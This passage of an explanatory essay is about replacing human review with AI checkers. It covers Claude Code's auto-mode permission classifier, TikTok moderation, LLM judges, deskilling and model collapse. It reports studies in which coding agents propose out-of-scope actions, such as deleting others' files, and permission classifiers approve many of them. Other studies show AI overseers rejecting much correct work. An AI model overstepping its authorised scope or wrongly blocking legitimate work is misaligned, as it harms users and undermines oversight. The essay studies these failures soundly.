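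In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harder tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because the difference comes from the kind of task tested.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

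| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the table does not rank the products fairly. But none of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

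Using a more capable model as the checker did not reliably reduce missed actions. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the rules helped much more. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule, such as whose files the agent could delete, that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added these rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rates on those actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents then repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

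The same problem of unrecorded information arises with loan officers and judges. A user who reads a prompt knows what they meant by the request, even if they never wrote it down, but the classifier has only the written part. Here the institution can record much of the missing information, which a court can't do with a defendant's demeanour.

Neither independent test included human reviewers, so neither shows that people would have done better. An attentive user might catch many of these actions, but the testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the obviously dangerous commands.

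### Whether the classifier copied its users

Users' past approvals would have been poor training data, because a model could match 97% of users' decisions by approving everything. Even a model that copied the 1,053 testers perfectly would have let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

Going by Anthropic's March post, auto mode replaced human oversight without copying it. The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model that followed written instructions, including more than twenty default rules about what to block. Anthropic mentions no training on users' approvals.

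The classifier therefore did not learn the users' habit of clicking "approve", and ending manual approval did not make its training data outdated. It can still fail because it lacks information the user had, or because people and agents adapt to its rules.

Human decisions did shape the testing. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and Anthropic used them to tune the first stage. These are selective labels, because a dangerous action never entered the set if an employee approved it and nobody noticed. The 17% miss rate therefore covers only dangers that people had recognised.

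Anthropic's own staff now use auto mode by default, so they get fewer prompts at which they could refuse an action. Anthropic planned to keep enlarging the test set. Incident reports can still add to it, but they will tend to come from actions with visible consequences. A company in this position could ask people to review a random sample of the actions its classifier approved.

Some users have kept part of the old policy. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode for sensitive work on production systems and checking each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work. These examples show that people can divide the work this way, but not how many do, because Anthropic chose which customers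 to feature.

### TikTok's moderators in Berlin

Content moderators decide which posts a platform should remove. In 2025 TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to close their department, cut about 150 jobs, and give the work to AI and outside contractors. heise online's *Berlin* quotes their union, Verdi, as saying that the employees "have trained the AI themselves" and that it was now replacing them.

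If Verdi is right, this case is a much closer example than Claude Code of a model replacing the people who produced its training signal. But the union did not explain how the training worked. The moderators' ordinary decisions may have served as labels, or the moderators may have corrected the software's mistakes. Corrections would have helped more with the software's own errors, as in DAgger, but they stop when the moderators leave.

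Verdi also said that the software repeatedly marked posts with rainbow flags as controversial or as hate speech because it did not understand context. The claim comes from one side of a labour dispute and includes no error rate. heise online asked TikTok for comment, but its article contains no reply.

TikTok had defended similar cuts in Britain a year earlier. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), the company told staff that using more technology would improve accuracy and consistency. A spokesperson said that automated technologies already removed 80% of the content that broke TikTok's rules, and that the company expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year.

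The 80% figure measures the software's share of removals, not its accuracy. Suppose users post 1,000 videos that break the rules. Software removes 640, moderators remove 160, and 200 stay up, so software accounts for 80% of removals. If the platform dismisses the moderators and the software performs as before, the software's share rises to 100%, but 360 videos stay up.

Appeals would not reveal the extra 160, because users don't appeal decisions to leave their own videos up. Appeals can expose wrongful removals, but only those that users contest and a reviewer overturns. If the same software decided the appeals, it might confirm most of its own mistakes, and the low rate of successful appeals would look like high accuracy. Having people check random samples of both removed and remaining videos would measure accuracy better.

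Contractors could do that work, and TikTok planned to use them, so it was not giving up human labels altogether. But their labels would reflect a different historical policy. If the contractors apply the rules differently from the Berlin staff, a model trained on both sets of labels would learn a mixture of the two policies.

### How many human ratings to keep

Companies also use language models as judges, for example to grade a chatbot's answers. They often justify this by showing that the model agrees with human raters on a test sample, and then stop using human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes keeping a random sample of human ratings permanently and using it to correct the AI judge's results.

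In the simplest version, the AI judge rates every answer and people rate a random sample. Suppose the judge rates 400 answers and passes 90% of them. People rate a random 100 of the 400 and pass four fewer of those 100 than the judge did. The corrected pass rate for all 400 is 90 − 4 = 86%.

The correction is valid even if the AI judge is poor, because the researchers know exactly how likely each answer was to get a human rating. A worse judge only makes the estimate less precise, so the researchers need more human ratings to compensate. With selective labels, the probability that a case gets a label depends on a decision-maker's unrecorded reasons.

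Kim gives a formula for the trade-off. Let n* be the number of human ratings a study would need without any AI, N the number of AI ratings, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings can predict. Rearranged, the formula for the number of human ratings needed is

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

If the study would need 200 human ratings without AI, the formula gives:

| R² | With 400 AI ratings | With 2,000 AI ratings | With unlimited AI ratings |
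|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column is n*(1 − R²), a minimum that no number of AI ratings can reduce. Only a better judge can.

AI judges may be good at some parts of a task and poor at others. Kim cites a study of empathy in conversation in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the aspect they rated, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It therefore makes sense to use more human ratings where the judge is weak. In an example with two kinds of answers, 500 of each, the judge has an R² of 0.8 on the first kind and 0.3 on the second. The most efficient design needs 33 human ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. A design that puts most of the human ratings where the judge is good needs 195 for the same precision.

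The method estimates an average, so a bank can use it to estimate what share of its AI reviewer's decisions are wrong, but not to identify which ones. It also assumes that human ratings are correct and requires a value of R² from an earlier pilot study. That value may become outdated when the developers change the judge or the material it rates, so a single validation before the handover isn't enough.

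Human ratings are a useful check on an AI only if they are independent of its opinion. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, who analysed data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions with two defensible answers, a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, the specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

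These decisions had no right answer, so following the agent was not a mistake. But most of the "human" judgements largely reflected the agent's random choices, which is a problem for anyone collecting labels. Raters would avoid this by giving their verdict before they learn the AI's.

### AI overseers that reject correct work

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that language models checking another model's work rejected too much of it, whereas organisations tend to worry that such reviewers will approve too much. They asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each of 19 tasks had a correct version and a version that broke one requirement, and the models could always see customer reviews that revealed the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending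 assistant seemed to have checked its work, from no description of its checks to a long one asserting that it had verified each requirement.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however long the account. But a detailed account made some of them reject much more correct work:

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, longest account | Longest account, with each review labelled by restaurant |
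|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% respectively. In the first two columns, the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, and this was the overseers' most common reason for rejecting correct work. Labelling the reviews removed that reason, but the three susceptible models still became stricter as the accounts grew longer. They often rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed one of the requirements.

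The models' stated confidence did not always help identify their errors. Qwen3-Next-80B's average stated confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. A company that sent only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would miss nearly all of these wrong rejections.

Across all five overseers, a detailed account, compared with none, raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60% and cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that this trade is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. The study covered only one simple kind of task, with no hidden errors, and had no human comparison group.

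Wrongful rejections can also distort later training data. If the company discards rejected work, the remaining labels cover only work the overseer accepted, and a model trained on that work would learn what the overseer accepts. People can correct the labels if the overseer sends them the rejected work, but they may end up doing much of the reviewing that the AI was meant to take over.

### Colonoscopy without AI

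People who no longer review every case may get worse at reviewing. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors used AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

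Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may explain the result. Critics pointed out that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years.

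Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, compared with 28.4% of those examined without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. Loss of skill could also have lowered the rate with AI. The study can't separate these explanations, which is another reason to interpret its results cautiously.

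A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to continue without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided. The Polish result is a good reason to run such a trial, but it does not establish how much skill doctors lose or whether a little practice would restore it.

Blocking fell during Anthropic's experiment because testers became less attentive within one session, not because they had lost a skill through disuse. A rest might have restored their attention.

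In the Polish centres, doctors still carried out every examination and worked without AI on some days. If AI replaced them fully, they would get no practice. A loss of skill would also damage the labels, because a model learns what an adenoma looks like from the ones that doctors found. If unaided doctors miss more adenomas, their examinations are a poorer check on the AI.

### Training on the model's own output

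Without new human labels, an organisation may train its next model on the output of the last one. Research on language models has shown that doing this repeatedly can cause model collapse, in which successive models lose the rarer kinds of example and drift away from the original data.

Suppose 1% of the posts on a platform are in a regional dialect. A model learns from 100 posts and then writes 100 new ones, on average in the same proportions, to train the next model. At a 1% share, the chance that a random set of 100 posts contains no dialect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A model trained on such a set has no examples of the dialect and can't produce any, so no later model can either. Larger samples slow this loss, but the dialect's share still changes at random from round to round and can still reach zero.

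In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its previous version, and its performance declined. The decline was much milder when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round.

Later work examined the assumption that each round's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead added each model's output to the original human data and all earlier outputs. Errors rose steadily when they replaced the data but stayed bounded when they accumulated it, both in a mathematical model and in experiments with text, images and molecules. Hardt says the stabilising effect of fresh or accumulated real data is consistent with the stable-signal result for predictive models.

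A simple case shows why. A model has to learn one average, such as the mean length of a post, and each round adds the same number of examples. The table gives its expected squared error as a multiple of the error after one round on human data:

| Training data from the second round on | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% new human data, 90% previous model's output | 1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
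| All earlier data, plus the previous model's output | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the first row, every round adds a new sampling error. In the second, the human data shrink the inherited error by a tenth each round. In the third, round t contributes 1/t of the data, so the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound for linear regression has the same form.

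These figures cover only random error. Suppose each model also adds a bias of 0.1 units in the same direction. After 100 rounds, the total bias is 9.9 units if the output replaces the old data. With 10% new human data, it has leveled off at about 0.9. If all the data accumulate, it is only 0.4, but it keeps growing slowly because the human share has fallen to 1% and no new human data arrive to correct it.

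An AI reviewer differs somewhat from a model that writes its own training text, because it produces only the labels. The payments, videos and patients it reviews still come from the outside world, so rare kinds of case do not vanish from the inputs. If a bank retrains its fraud model on the model's own verdicts, the new model can match those verdicts perfectly, repeating every mistake, without learning anything about fraud.

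Keeping the old human labels would limit that drift, but it would not help with kinds of fraud that appeared after the reviewers left, because the old records contain no examples of them. The simple case above leaves out this problem by assuming that the average being learned never changes. When fraud methods do change, the model needs new labels from an outside source. Some of these arrive without a reviewer, as when a customer reports a stolen payment. In content moderation, the label is a judgement about whether a post breaks a rule, so someone still has to make it.
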